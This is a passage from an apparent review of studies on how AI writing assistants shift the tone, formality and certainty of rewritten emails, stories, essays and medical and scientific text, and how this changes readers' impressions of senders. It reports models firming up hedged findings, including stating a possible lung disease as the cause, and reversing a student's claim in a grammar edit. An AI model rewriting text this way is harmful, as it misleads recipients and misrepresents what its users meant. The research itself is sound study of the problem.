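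The evidence that assistants change tone beyond the effect of ordinary rewording is stronger for toxicity than for politeness. Back-translation, the control, kept 92% of the toxicity signal, whereas Qwen2.5-7B kept only 76% after changing slightly more of the text. The two kept about the same share of the politeness signal. Some of the politeness loss may therefore come from rewording of any kind, although Llama-3.1-8B lost far more than expected from the control.

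Qwen3-14B looks much safer when asked to polish, largely because it changed little of the text. It kept between 94% and 105% of every social signal. (A figure above 100% means the reader ranked the polished messages slightly better than the originals.) When Chen and Chen asked it for a more professional version, it changed nearly three times as much and kept 81% of the politeness signal.

### Rude messages change most

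Retention only reflects how well the reader can rank senders. If an assistant made every message more polite by the same amount, retention would be 100%, even though every recipient would get a different impression. Chen and Chen therefore also plot a compression curve, which compares the reader's average score for polished messages, *h*, with its average score for the originals, *g*. They fit two straight lines that meet at a bend, *τ*:

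$$h \approx a + \beta_{-}\min(g-\tau,\,0) + \beta_{+}\max(g-\tau,\,0)$$

The two β terms are the slopes on either side of the bend. A slope of 1 fully preserves the differences between senders, and a slope of 0 removes them. For politeness under Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 0.42 at the rude end and 0.88 at the polite end. The reader scored the rudest fifth of requests 0.70 standard deviations more polite after polishing, and the politest fifth 0.22.

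If the same held for office email, an assistant would change Ana's blunt message to Joel more than her warm one, and Joel would be less likely to notice that she was annoyed. Ana might have wanted that, but it would be a problem if she meant him to notice.

Joel could correct for the assistant if he knew that it raised the tone of every message by the same amount, but not if it turned different originals into nearly the same text. To find out which was happening, Chen and Chen retrained their reader on polished messages. Its politeness correlation rose from 0.387 to 0.488, which closed 54% of the gap to the original 0.575. For toxicity, retraining closed 39% of the gap.

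Disclosing the polishing helped even less. When Chen and Chen told a general-purpose language model that an AI had polished the messages and asked it to judge the original writers, its politeness correlation was 0.237, compared with 0.241 when it wasn't told.

The losses also vary by sender. In a simulation where half the senders polished their messages with Llama-3.1-8B, ranking by toxicity identified 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided, but 6% of those who used the model.

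These numbers may not apply directly to the assistant in an office email program, because all four models are small and open, the messages are in English and have no surrounding conversation, and the readers are software. Chen and Chen also didn't compare the models with human editors. A tactful colleague might remove just as much rudeness when polishing a message.

### Formal and warm at the same time

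Zhao and Hawkins gave 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) the same scenarios to see which kind of politeness models favour. In each scenario, someone asked a speaker for an opinion on something such as a presentation or a song. The scenario stated how much the speaker had liked it, from zero to three hearts, and in most cases whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both.

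Both people and models used more positive politeness, such as compliments, as the ratings went up. People also used less negative politeness, such as hedges and indirect phrases, since good news needs little softening. The models kept using hedges and indirect phrases even when the speaker had loved the performance. Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners would take a hedged compliment as fainter praise than the speaker intended.

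The models used more negative politeness than people do, but it isn't clear that readers mind. A separate group of people preferred the model's reply to the human one in 66% of trials, and the mix of politeness strategies did not differ significantly between the replies they chose and those they rejected. The habit might carry over to rewriting, but the experiment didn't test this, because the models wrote their replies from scratch. All three models are also now old.

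In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting on workplace emails. They built a game in which players act as a human resources officer and write emails to solve awkward problems. In one scenario, the player must refuse a new engineer's request for a private office without dampening his enthusiasm for the job. Nguyen and colleagues analysed over 600 emails by people and models. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each paragraph from 1 to 7 for formality and for empathy, meaning how far the writer tries to understand and help the recipient.

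Nguyen and colleagues found that most emails written by models were both formal and empathetic, while those written by people varied much more. When models rewrote the human emails, they moved them towards the same formal, empathetic tone, and the emails furthest from that tone changed most. The researchers also asked a Qwen model to rewrite emails so that they would score 1 out of 7 for both formality and empathy. It failed until they showed it examples of curt human emails.

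GPT-4o judged whether each email solved the problem, and it passed only 23.5% of the human emails, compared with 54% for the best model. Rewriting often raised the pass rate of human emails. People therefore have a practical reason to accept the shift if software will read their mail, but the pass rate is weak evidence of what a human recipient would prefer. The game also exaggerates the contrast in tone, because some players became annoyed after failing repeatedly and it showed in their emails. The players all wrote as an officer of the company, whereas Ana is asking her own manager for something, so the same rise in formality might look more deferential in her email.

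Personal stories change in a similar direction. van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, took 300 first-person accounts from sources such as Reddit and oral histories, and had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrite them under three different instructions. That made 2,700 rewrites. He measured 13 features of style, and when he asked the models to improve the stories, all 13 moved in the same direction for all three models. Here are some of the average changes:

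| Feature | Change when asked to "improve" |
|---|---|
| Contractions, such as "can't" | −31% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Average word length | +9% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Dashes | +326% |

In one story about a break-up, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying", which states the same fact but makes the writer seem more composed. Van Nuenen also found more phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back", and fewer words such as "because", so the narrators seem to have already made sense of what happened to them.

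GPT-5.4 changed the 13 features by an average of 0.60 standard deviations, Claude by 1.29 and Gemini by 1.45. Van Nuenen chose these features because earlier research had linked them to style, so their agreement doesn't mean that every aspect of a text changes in the same way. He also doesn't know which changes a reader would notice.

Rewrites become both more formal and more emotional because formality is negative politeness, concern is positive politeness, and an assistant can add both. For example, "I completely understand how frustrating this must be, and I appreciate your patience" combines the two in one sentence. Chen and Chen found a similar rise in emotion with Llama-3.1-8B, whose polished messages seemed more empathetic and more distressed to the reader whatever level they started from. Distress rose by 0.61 standard deviations in the calmest fifth of messages.

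### Facts become firmer

Most assistants remove doubt from statements of fact, even if they hedge too much when they give feedback.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models either paraphrased the findings or rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*, and either paraphrased the radiology sentences or simplified them for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each original with its rewrite, without knowing which was which, and judged whether one expressed the main finding with more certainty. Its judgments matched the human consensus at least as well as the average person's did, though people often disagreed with each other.

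The table shows how often the certainty changed in either direction.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

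These rates include slight differences as well as clear ones, so 75% doesn't mean that three quarters of the sentences went from "may" to "is". But some of the changes were serious. One radiology report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause.

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty between 1.5 and 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both scientific findings and radiology text. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often in scientific findings, but in radiology text it raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it. Llama 3.3 70B was also balanced on scientific findings, but it lowered certainty more often than it raised it in radiology text.

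The upward bias in certainty can't be explained entirely by cautious sentences having more room to become confident. Belem and colleagues compared equally large groups of the least and most certain originals. On the scientific findings, four of the five models raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

Larger models still had this problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of findings when it rewrote them as news, and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 69.5%. The full GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, but it raised certainty in only 15.1% and lowered it about twice as often, so an auditor can't assume that a new assistant has the usual bias toward raising certainty.

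Repeated rewriting can make the bias worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Repeatedly pressing the "improve" button on a delicate email may have a similar effect, although Belem and colleagues didn't test emails.

### How can a message become more hedged and more certain?

These results conflict only if all hedges serve the same purpose. Some hedges express tact and others express doubt, so an assistant could add tactful hedges to a message's request and remove expressions of doubt from its factual claims.

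Suppose Ana isn't certain when the quote expires, and an assistant rewrites her note.

- **Original:** I think the quote runs out on Friday. Send me your decision by noon on Thursday.
- **Rewrite:** As the quote expires on Friday, would you possibly be able to share your decision by noon on Thursday?

Ana now seems less sure that she is allowed to ask and more sure of the date. The first change affects how Joel sees their relationship, and the second affects what he believes about the supplier. Software that counts hedges would miss both changes because each version has one hedge.

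This is the most plausible way to reconcile the evidence, but it is still a hypothesis. Zhao and Hawkins studied feedback on people's work, and Belem and colleagues studied scientific and medical findings. Neither team scored requests and factual claims in the same messages. They also used different models, and some GPT and Llama models don't fit the second half of the pattern.

The evidence also doesn't show what an assistant would do with a factual reproach such as "I think the decision was due on Monday". It might keep "I think" to spare Joel's feelings or delete it to make the sentence crisper. Feedback is a mixed case too, since "your talk was good" is both a claim about the talk and a judgment of the person who gave it.

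### Does the content stay fixed?

Researchers often check whether a rewrite kept the original meaning by comparing the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together.

By this measure, rewrites preserve content well. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three older models polish 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 scientific texts. When they compared the rewrites with the originals, 87% of similarity scores were above 0.95 out of 1. Yet the complexity of the writing varied 21% to 50% less from text to text after rewriting. Van Nuenen's rewrites had average similarities between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.22 for unrelated stories, and he concluded that mainly the style had changed.

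Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly chose who could use an AI model:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| No AI allowed | 45 |
| AI allowed, little or no use to generate text | 28 |
| AI allowed, heavy use | 27 |

The middle group includes 12 people who refused to let the AI write any of their essay. Heavy users had a 68.9% higher share of essays that took no side than the group without AI, so the 27 heavy users produced about as many neutral essays as the 45 people writing alone. Heavy users also felt that their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

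A shift from arguing for an answer to writing a neutral essay would be a change of content. But the researchers randomly assigned access to the AI, not heavy use of it, so people with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been the most eager to let it write the essay. Most of the heavy users were also having text drafted for them, which gives an assistant much more freedom than a request to tidy up an email.

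Abdulhai and colleagues' second experiment is closer to editing. They had three models revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. The students had also revised these essays after expert feedback, which provided a human standard for comparison. The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

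Abdulhai and colleagues say that this happened even with "minimal" edits, but their prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which few people would read as a request for minimal changes. When they asked only for grammar corrections and left out the expert's feedback, the essays barely changed. The average shift was 0.039 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal" edits. Grammar edits shifted the essays further when the models also saw the feedback, as might be expected, since the experts had commented on claims and evidence as well as wording.

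Small average shifts can hide bad errors in individual edits. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. A grammar edit by Claude Haiku reversed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted the "perhaps".

Embeddings are a poor way to catch this, because both versions are about the same cars and the same country and use many of the same words. A high similarity score is good evidence that a rewrite has kept the subject, but not that it has kept a deadline, a "not" or a "perhaps". An auditor needs the slower check described earlier, with a reader who hasn't seen the original. Light editing of a short email will probably preserve its content most of the time. That assumption is much less safe when the sender asks for a full rewrite, and unsafe when the assistant writes the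 draft.

### Why do the shifts arise?

The simplest explanation for changes in tone is that people ask for them. "Polish this" invites changes, and somebody who asks for a more professional email should expect it to become more formal. Chen and Chen's results partly support this. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B only to correct grammar, it changed 6% of the tokens and kept 99% of the politeness signal. When they asked for a more professional version, it changed 63% of the tokens and kept 42% of the signal.

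The wording of the instruction doesn't explain the direction of the changes very well. Van Nuenen compared "improve the following story" with "rewrite the following story", which doesn't imply that the original was lacking. The average effect was about the same (1.16 standard deviations for "rewrite" and 1.11 for "improve"), and each of the 13 features moved in the same direction with both prompts. Explicit requests to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them. The models' standard for a good rewrite must therefore come from something other than the instruction.

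Chen and Chen point to style-guide norms as an explanation. Llama-3.1-8B removed repeated punctuation from 84% of the messages that had it, swearing from 82%, exclamation marks from 71% and intensifiers such as "very" from 65%. By style-guide standards, all of these are excessive, but people also use them to show anger in writing. A model can't distinguish careless exclamation marks from deliberate ones by the text alone. Style-guide norms explain the lost hostility well but explain less of the change in politeness, since questions to Wikipedia editors presumably contain little swearing.

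Van Nuenen's results suggest that the norm is a preferred style rather than a list of banned forms. Contractions became rarer in transcripts of speech but slightly more common in written recollections that were already formal, whereas a rule against contractions would have reduced them in both.

Genre norms might also explain some of the added certainty, because science journalists often drop scientists' hedges. Belem and colleagues therefore applied the same test to news sentences people wrote about the same findings. Certainty had changed in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' versions. The human writers may have had other information and aims, so this isn't a strict comparison. Still, the models seem to have changed certainty well beyond what journalistic convention would explain, and they also changed it in plain paraphrases, where no such convention applies.

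A third explanation is training on human preferences. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on people's judgments of which answers are better. If those people favour answers that sound kind and confident, the model will learn to write that way for everybody. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that training against harmful output encourages negative politeness. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that optimizing for broad approval, with little information about what each user wants, produces text that is both more emotional and more analytical. Belem and colleagues cite research on question answering that found a preference for expressing certainty only after this kind of training.

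That last result is the best direct evidence for the explanation, but it concerns answers to questions, not rewrites. The argument about politeness also has a gap. People in Zhao and Hawkins's experiment preferred the models' replies, but the politeness strategies in those replies had no detectable effect on that preference, so it isn't obvious that their votes would teach a model to hedge.

Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims they treat as true and weaken those they treat as doubtful. They asked the models about each scientific claim and found no meaningful relationship between the answers and the change in the claim's certainty.

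The evidence best fits the view that the instruction largely determines how much a model changes a message, while the model's training determines the direction of the change. It is much harder to tell which part of the training is responsible. A model could learn the norms of formal writing from published prose before anyone rates its answers, and preference training could then strengthen them. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare how one model rewrites the same messages before and after preference training, which none of these experiments did.

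## Do readers judge the sender differently?

Software can detect that a rewrite has more commas and fewer contractions, but Joel may not notice either change. A shift in tone matters to Ana mainly if it changes what he thinks of her or what he does about her request. To find out whether it does, researchers have to show people's own writing and the assisted version to readers who don't know which is which.

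Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this kind, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They used political opinions instead of emails, which limits what Ana can learn from their results, but they measured readers' impressions in unusual detail.

### What strangers infer from a paragraph

In the main experiment, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions, on subjects such as immigration and healthcare. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o, all now superseded) wrote its own paragraph from either the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph. The writer could then edit the model's paragraph until it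 reflected their opinion.

Another 10,017 people, who didn't know that AI might be involved, each read ten paragraphs and rated them on 29 attributes. These covered the writer's opinion, personality, emotions and background, as well as the quality of the writing. About ten people read each paragraph.

Every writer supplied both an unassisted and an assisted paragraph on the same proposition, so differences between people who like using AI and people who avoid it can't explain the results. The main analysis left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since they presumably wouldn't have sent the AI's version. Including those cases didn't change the conclusions.

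For attributes rated from 0 to 100, Röttger and colleagues report an average marginal effect, which is the average difference between the ratings that their statistical model predicts with and without assistance. The effect for confidence was +7.8, so if readers would have rated a typical writer's own paragraph 60, they would rate the assisted one about 68. Individual writers' ratings could rise by much more, or fall. The average shift was about a third of the standard deviation of confidence ratings for unassisted paragraphs, which was 24.1.

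These are the results closest to a writer's standing and relationships:

| Readers' impression of the writer | Effect of assistance |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | +9.6 points |
| Confident | +7.8 points |
| Friendly | +4.5 points |
| Extreme in his or her opinion | +4.5 points |
| Open to changing his or her mind | −0.8 points |
| Disgusted | −3.5 points |
| Angry | −3.7 points |
| More educated | Odds × 5.3 |
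| Higher income | Odds × 4.4 |
| Native speaker of English | Odds × 4.1 |

The table gives odds ratios for education and income because these are measured in categories, not points. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a reader thinks Ana has a degree. The odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 5.3 gives odds of 2.27, or a 69% chance. That is a very large change in how educated somebody seems, and much larger than the change in how friendly they seem.

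The biggest effect on the 100-point scale was on how informative the paragraph seemed, at +23.4. Much of what impressed readers may therefore have been content the model added rather than tone, since a model that receives only a number has to invent all the reasons.

### Rewrites change impressions less than drafts

Two thirds of the assisted paragraphs were drafts that a model wrote from a rating or bullet points. These drafts changed readers' impressions more than a model's edits of a full paragraph did. Ratings of the 20 attributes shifted by an average of 10.5 points on the 100-point scale, regardless of direction, when the model received only a rating, and by 10.2 when it received bullet points. When it received the full paragraph, the average shift was 6.0 points if it was asked to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was asked to "rewrite" it.

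The average effect across all the inputs was about 8.7 points, so a full-paragraph rewrite had a little over 60% of that effect. If the effect on confidence shrank in the same proportion, rewriting would make a writer seem about 5 points more confident instead of 7.8. This estimate is rough because the effects on some attributes may shrink more than others, but it is a better guide than the 7.8-point figure to what happens when Ana asks an assistant to tidy up an email she has already written.

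Writers let most of these changes through. They edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and the median edited version was still 96% similar to the original, compared character by character. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, most often because they thought it reflected their opinion better. Yet when Röttger and colleagues asked how acceptable various changes would be, writers rated seeming more politically extreme at 35 out of 100 on average, and seeming clearer at 81. Warning another group of writers about such effects didn't reliably make them edit more.

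Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, asked 175 employed adults in Japan and the United States to write to an imaginary supervisor they had known for years. On average, at least 85% of the words in the final emails came from the AI's draft, even though people were writing to a boss and a confirmation box asked whether they were sure they wanted to send the email. Nobody's job was at stake in either experiment, but reading a draft before sending it seems to be a weak safeguard against unwanted changes of tone.

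### Hesitant writers gain the most confidence

The average effects hide large differences between writers. A writer whose own paragraph was at the 10th percentile for confidence seemed 18.3 points more confident with assistance, compared with only 2.6 points at the 90th percentile.

Part of this difference is probably regression to the mean. With ten readers per paragraph, some paragraphs get a low score by chance and would have scored higher with ten other readers. But chance doesn't explain why assisted writers also became harder to tell apart. The standard deviation of the confidence ratings fell from 24.1 to 20.5, and readers' judgments became significantly more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes. Chen and Chen, who used software as the reader, found a similar narrowing when models polished rude messages.

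Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' answers to the same questions about themselves, and found that AI assistance made readers less accurate. Writers can be wrong about themselves, but they are the best available authority on how confident they feel. Assistance could have made readers more accurate, for example by helping a shy writer show how firmly he or she holds an opinion.

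### Trust and persuasion

Two more experiments tested whether these impressions affect what readers do and believe. In the first, 802 new readers played a trust game. Each saw four paragraphs and received 20p with each one, to keep or share with its author. Readers were told that the author would receive three times whatever they gave and could decide how much to return, but the researchers had fixed the return. A reader who gives more presumably trusts the author more.

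In the second experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after reading somebody's paragraph about it. The researchers measured how far each reader moved towards the paragraph's position.

Both experiments used the same 400 pairs of paragraphs. In half of the pairs, the AI had changed readers' earlier impressions of the writer very little, and in the other half it had changed them a lot. This table gives the advantage of assisted over unassisted writing:

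| How much AI had changed impressions | Extra money given, out of 20p | Extra movement in opinion, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 0.58p | None detected |
| A lot | 2.49p | 2.87 points |
| All pairs | 1.56p | 1.41 points |

Röttger and colleagues conclude that these effects come from distortion by AI and not from assistance as such. The data don't quite establish this, because the researchers selected pairs by how much impressions had changed, which they couldn't assign at random. AI changed impressions most where the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the pairs with large changes probably included many poor human paragraphs. A competent AI paragraph would then win by a wider margin in those pairs, even if it were no different from the AI paragraphs in the pairs with small changes. Researchers could rule this out by making several rewrites of the same paragraph that change impressions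 by different amounts.

The results are also hard to attribute to tone, because the measure of change included how informative and clear the writing seemed, and all the assisted paragraphs in these two experiments were drafted from bullet points. The experiments do show that strangers act on what they infer from assisted writing when they have no other information.

### Sounding friendlier or tougher in a negotiation

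Ana wants something from Joel, whereas the political paragraphs contained no requests. Hagedorn and Klinger (2026), in *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, studied a situation closer to hers. In two experiments, 1,532 people in the UK imagined they were negotiating with a bicycle repair shop over price, warranty and delivery time. Each wrote the shop one sentence saying how they felt about its offers so far.

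An assistant then advised them either to sound friendlier, to make a good impression, or to sound more assertive, to get a better offer. One version used a classifier to detect the sentence's tone and recommended the opposite. The other used no AI and gave one of the two pieces of advice at random. Both versions only gave advice, and just under half of the participants chose to revise their sentence themselves.

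In a third experiment, 408 new people played the role of the shop. Each read ten messages, with no mention of AI, and rated them on scales from 1 to 9. Different people saw the original and revised versions of the same message.

| Advice to the sender | Rating by the recipient | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound friendly (AI) | Would enjoy working with this customer | 3.77 | 4.62 |
| Sound friendly (no AI) | Would enjoy working with this customer | 3.75 | 4.67 |
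| Sound assertive (AI) | Would make concessions | 5.20 | 4.71 |
| Sound assertive (no AI) | Would make concessions | 5.16 | 4.19 |

The friendlier revisions improved the recipient's impression of the customer by nearly a point, whichever version of the assistant had given the advice. The assertive revisions made recipients less willing to concede. Hagedorn and Klinger had expected the opposite, because earlier research found that anger can make a negotiator seem tough. In the scenario, the shop had already conceded a lot, so perhaps a customer who kept pushing seemed ungrateful.

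Recipients also rated the assertive revisions made without AI as more negative in tone than those made with it (4.47 against 4.17), and the revisions made without AI lost the most goodwill. This suggests that recipients were reacting to tone. However, nobody checked whether the revisions kept the same content, and a customer who wants to sound assertive may well add a new demand. The recipients were also only predicting what they would do in an imaginary negotiation.

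Still, the result suggests that senders who ask an assistant to make an email "more assertive" may get the tone they wanted but a worse response to their request.

### A field experiment with real work emails

In *Playful AI in Professional Email*, Ben-Zion and Lazebnik (2026) measured recipients' behavior. Over three weeks, 121 employees at six companies sent 16,880 work emails. Each employee went through three periods in randomized order: writing unaided, having GPT-5 rewrite emails in a playful tone, and having it rewrite them in a professional tone.

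*A bot's email, opened by a bot, answered by a bot* (Harel, 2026), a Hebrew magazine article based on an interview with Lazebnik, describes the instructions given to GPT-5. It had to keep the facts, names, dates and requested actions the same. The professional version was formal, clear and concise. The playful version could borrow from pirates or the Middle Ages, so an email might open with "Ahoy" or promise something when the sun rises instead of tomorrow morning.

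Playful rewriting raised a score of emotional positivity by 0.068, and professional rewriting lowered it by 0.041. But neither had a detectable direct effect on how many emails recipients opened, how many they answered or how quickly they replied.

Positivity predicted behaviour when Ben-Zion and Lazebnik compared emails from the same sender. A one-point increase in the score was associated with 2.05 times the odds that the recipient opened the email and 3.32 times the odds of a reply. Harel's article reports that recipients opened about 50% of the most negative emails and 67% of the most positive, and replied to 14% and 33% respectively. The experiment did not find that reply rates fall when people ask AI to sound professional, and the article's conclusion that they plunge doesn't follow.

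Ben-Zion and Lazebnik interpret the link as an indirect effect of AI on behaviour, through tone. That may be partly right, but they randomized the type of rewriting, not how positive each email was. People write more cheerfully when they have good news or like the recipient, and those emails probably get more replies anyway. The link with opening makes this explanation more likely, because recipients normally use the sender's name, the subject line and perhaps a short preview to decide whether to open an email, before reading most of the text whose tone is supposed to persuade them.

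### Why might impressions change when behaviour doesn't?

One possible reason is that the change in tone was too small. Suppose that positivity really does cause replies, at the full strength of the correlation, and that recipients normally answer a quarter of emails. Playful rewriting raised positivity by 0.068 of a point, so it should multiply the odds of a reply by

$$3.32^{0.068} \approx 1.085$$

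This would raise the reply rate from 25% to about 26.6%. If the emails were evenly divided, each condition had about 5,600, and the difference between their reply rates would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, which makes an effect of 1.6 points hard to detect. The real uncertainty is greater because many emails came from the same employees. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect on replies, but it could easily have missed a small one.

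Whether and how quickly someone replies is also a crude measure of how they judge the sender. Joel has to answer Ana because the supplier's quote is about to expire, whatever he thinks of her tone. A slightly warmer email can change whether someone replies only if that person was close to ignoring it. If Joel came to see Ana as less sure of herself, he might reply just as promptly but overrule her more readily or give the next difficult supplier to somebody else, which open rates and response times wouldn't show.

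Some changes at work also need other people's cooperation. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which half of 7,137 workers received an AI tool built into their email, documents and meetings. The tool mainly affected things workers could change by themselves. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, but behaviour that required coordination changed little. The researchers weren't studying tone, so this is only an analogy, but a reply also depends on someone else's time and priorities.

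Joel also knows Ana, whereas the readers in the political experiment judged strangers from one paragraph each. Suppose he bases his view of her confidence on 50 past emails, weighted equally. If her next email seems 5 points more confident than usual, his impression rises by 5 / 51, or about 0.1 points. If she uses the assistant for another 50 emails, it rises by about 2.5 points. A field experiment in which each employee tries three styles in three weeks could miss a change this slow.

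Lazebnik told Harel something similar. Colleagues also meet in person, so a warm email is pleasant but not central to how they see each other, whereas a client or supplier may know the sender mostly online. The data only partly support this explanation. Positivity was more strongly linked to opening for emails sent outside the company, but it was linked to replies both inside and outside.

Familiarity could also have the opposite effect. Joel knows how Ana normally writes, so he might notice a sudden apology that a stranger would take for her usual manner. A change in tone that is small on average could therefore matter a good deal in the one message where it seems out of character. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that repeated contact could weaken or strengthen the effects they found.

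### Does Ana seem less powerful to Joel?

No published experiment appears to have measured how powerful or deferential a sender seems to readers who already know them when an AI has rewritten the message. This is the most important gap in the evidence on readers.

The political paragraphs can't fill this gap. In politeness theory, a paragraph about healthcare imposes almost nothing on its reader, and the reader has no rank relative to the writer, so the writer has little to apologise for and nobody to defer to. Confidence and education also differ from power. An intern with a doctorate can sound sure of the facts and still be afraid to ask the manager again for an answer.

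Sakai and colleagues studied a relationship that suits this question, because their participants wrote emails asking a supervisor for a favour, disagreeing with the supervisor or refusing a task. The AI drafts changed the number of apologies and polite request forms in the emails. But nobody sent the emails, and no supervisor said what impression they gave.

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring perceived power. In the study, 219 pairs of online workers discussed a policy issue by text message, and some of them were randomly given access to Google's suggested replies. Participants then rated their partner's dominance by scoring how well words such as "shy" and "outgoing" described them. A partner's actual use of the suggestions had no detectable effect on these ratings, but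 people who suspected their partner of using them rated that partner as more dominant. The participants were strangers of equal standing choosing short replies, so the result is weak evidence of how a manager would judge an employee after an AI assistant added two apologies to her request.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In Overbeck's research on writing without AI, people seemed more powerful when they wrote positively and less powerful when they wrote tentatively. According to INTHEBLACK's *What your work emails say about how others perceive you*, people also seemed less powerful when they expressed negative emotions and more powerful when they used analytical language. An assistant that makes Ana seem less angry and more confident might therefore raise her standing with Joel, but it may also add tentative words to her request. Joel could then think that Ana knows a lot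 about suppliers but is nervous about asking him for a decision.

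## Does assisted writing change the relationship?

When Ana uses an assistant to write to Joel, he might feel closer to her or trust her less, and the wording it suggests might change how she sees him. Much of the research on these effects goes back to two experiments by Hohenstein and colleagues on smart replies, the short suggested answers in email and messaging apps.

### Smart replies and the people suspected of using them

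In the first experiment, the pairs of online workers described earlier had to agree on three ways Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the site where they did small paid tasks, could better handle unfairly rejected work. Their chats averaged about seven minutes and 21 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person individually to see Google's smart replies or not, and nobody knew whether their partner had them. The researchers recruited 438 people and kept 424 for the analysis of messages and 361 for the analysis of ratings.

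People choose how often to tap a suggestion, so comparing heavy users with light users would partly compare two kinds of people. Hohenstein and colleagues used the random access to get around this. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{rating of partners with access} - \text{rating of partners without}}{\text{share of smart replies with access} - \text{share without}}$$

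The top line is a fair comparison because access was random, and the bottom line converts the effect of having smart replies into the effect of sending them. By this method, sending more smart replies made people seem more cooperative to their partners, who also felt closer to them.

Suspected use was associated with the opposite result. After the chat, the researchers explained what smart replies were and asked people how often their partner had used them. The more smart replies people thought their partner had used, the less cooperative they rated the partner and the less close they felt, even when the researchers controlled for actual use. Their guesses had only a 0.22 correlation with actual use, so some people were probably blamed for smart replies they never sent.

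The benefit of actually using smart replies may not come entirely from tone. People who had them sent 10.2% more messages per minute, and their partners may have liked the quick answers. The finding about suspicion is only a correlation, so someone who found their partner cold might have decided afterwards that software wrote the messages.

A second experiment, with 291 pairs, varied the tone of the suggestions. Negative suggestions, such as "No you are not", made conversations more negative than positive suggestions or Google's own did. But conversations with Google's suggestions weren't significantly more positive than those with no suggestions. The two experiments also had different results on whether the tone spreads to what people write themselves. In the first, people whose partners used more smart replies wrote more positively in their own words. In the second, the differences in tone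 almost disappeared when the researchers removed the smart replies from the transcripts.

The tools have changed since then. Smart replies are a few words long, but current assistants write whole messages, and USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications* describes memory features that help them imitate a user's voice. Some people now ask AI what to say rather than how to say it, such as whether to apologise after an argument. A smart reply like "I like it" can make a chat friendlier and is too short to obscure Ana's request with two apologies. A full rewrite can do that, so the benefits of smart replies may not carry over.

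### Can an assistant change how the sender sees the recipient?

*Exploring How AI-Suggested Politeness Strategies Influence Email Writing and Social Perception* (Zhang, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 52 people wrote emails with AI suggestions that used different politeness strategies. The writers tended to use the same strategy as the suggestions, especially if English wasn't their first language. When they saw more deferential suggestions, they also tended to see the relationship as more distant.

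If this is right, senders make the same backward inference as recipients, but from words they didn't choose. Suppose Ana starts a brisk note to her manager, Joel, and the assistant suggests "I'm so sorry to bother you". She has always put the distance between them at 1 on the made-up scale from 1 to 5, but the apology would suit a 4. She could decide that the suggestion doesn't suit the situation, or she could wonder whether she has been too familiar with Joel. Copying the apology might itself also make her feel that she had something to apologise for. Zhang's result fits both explanations.

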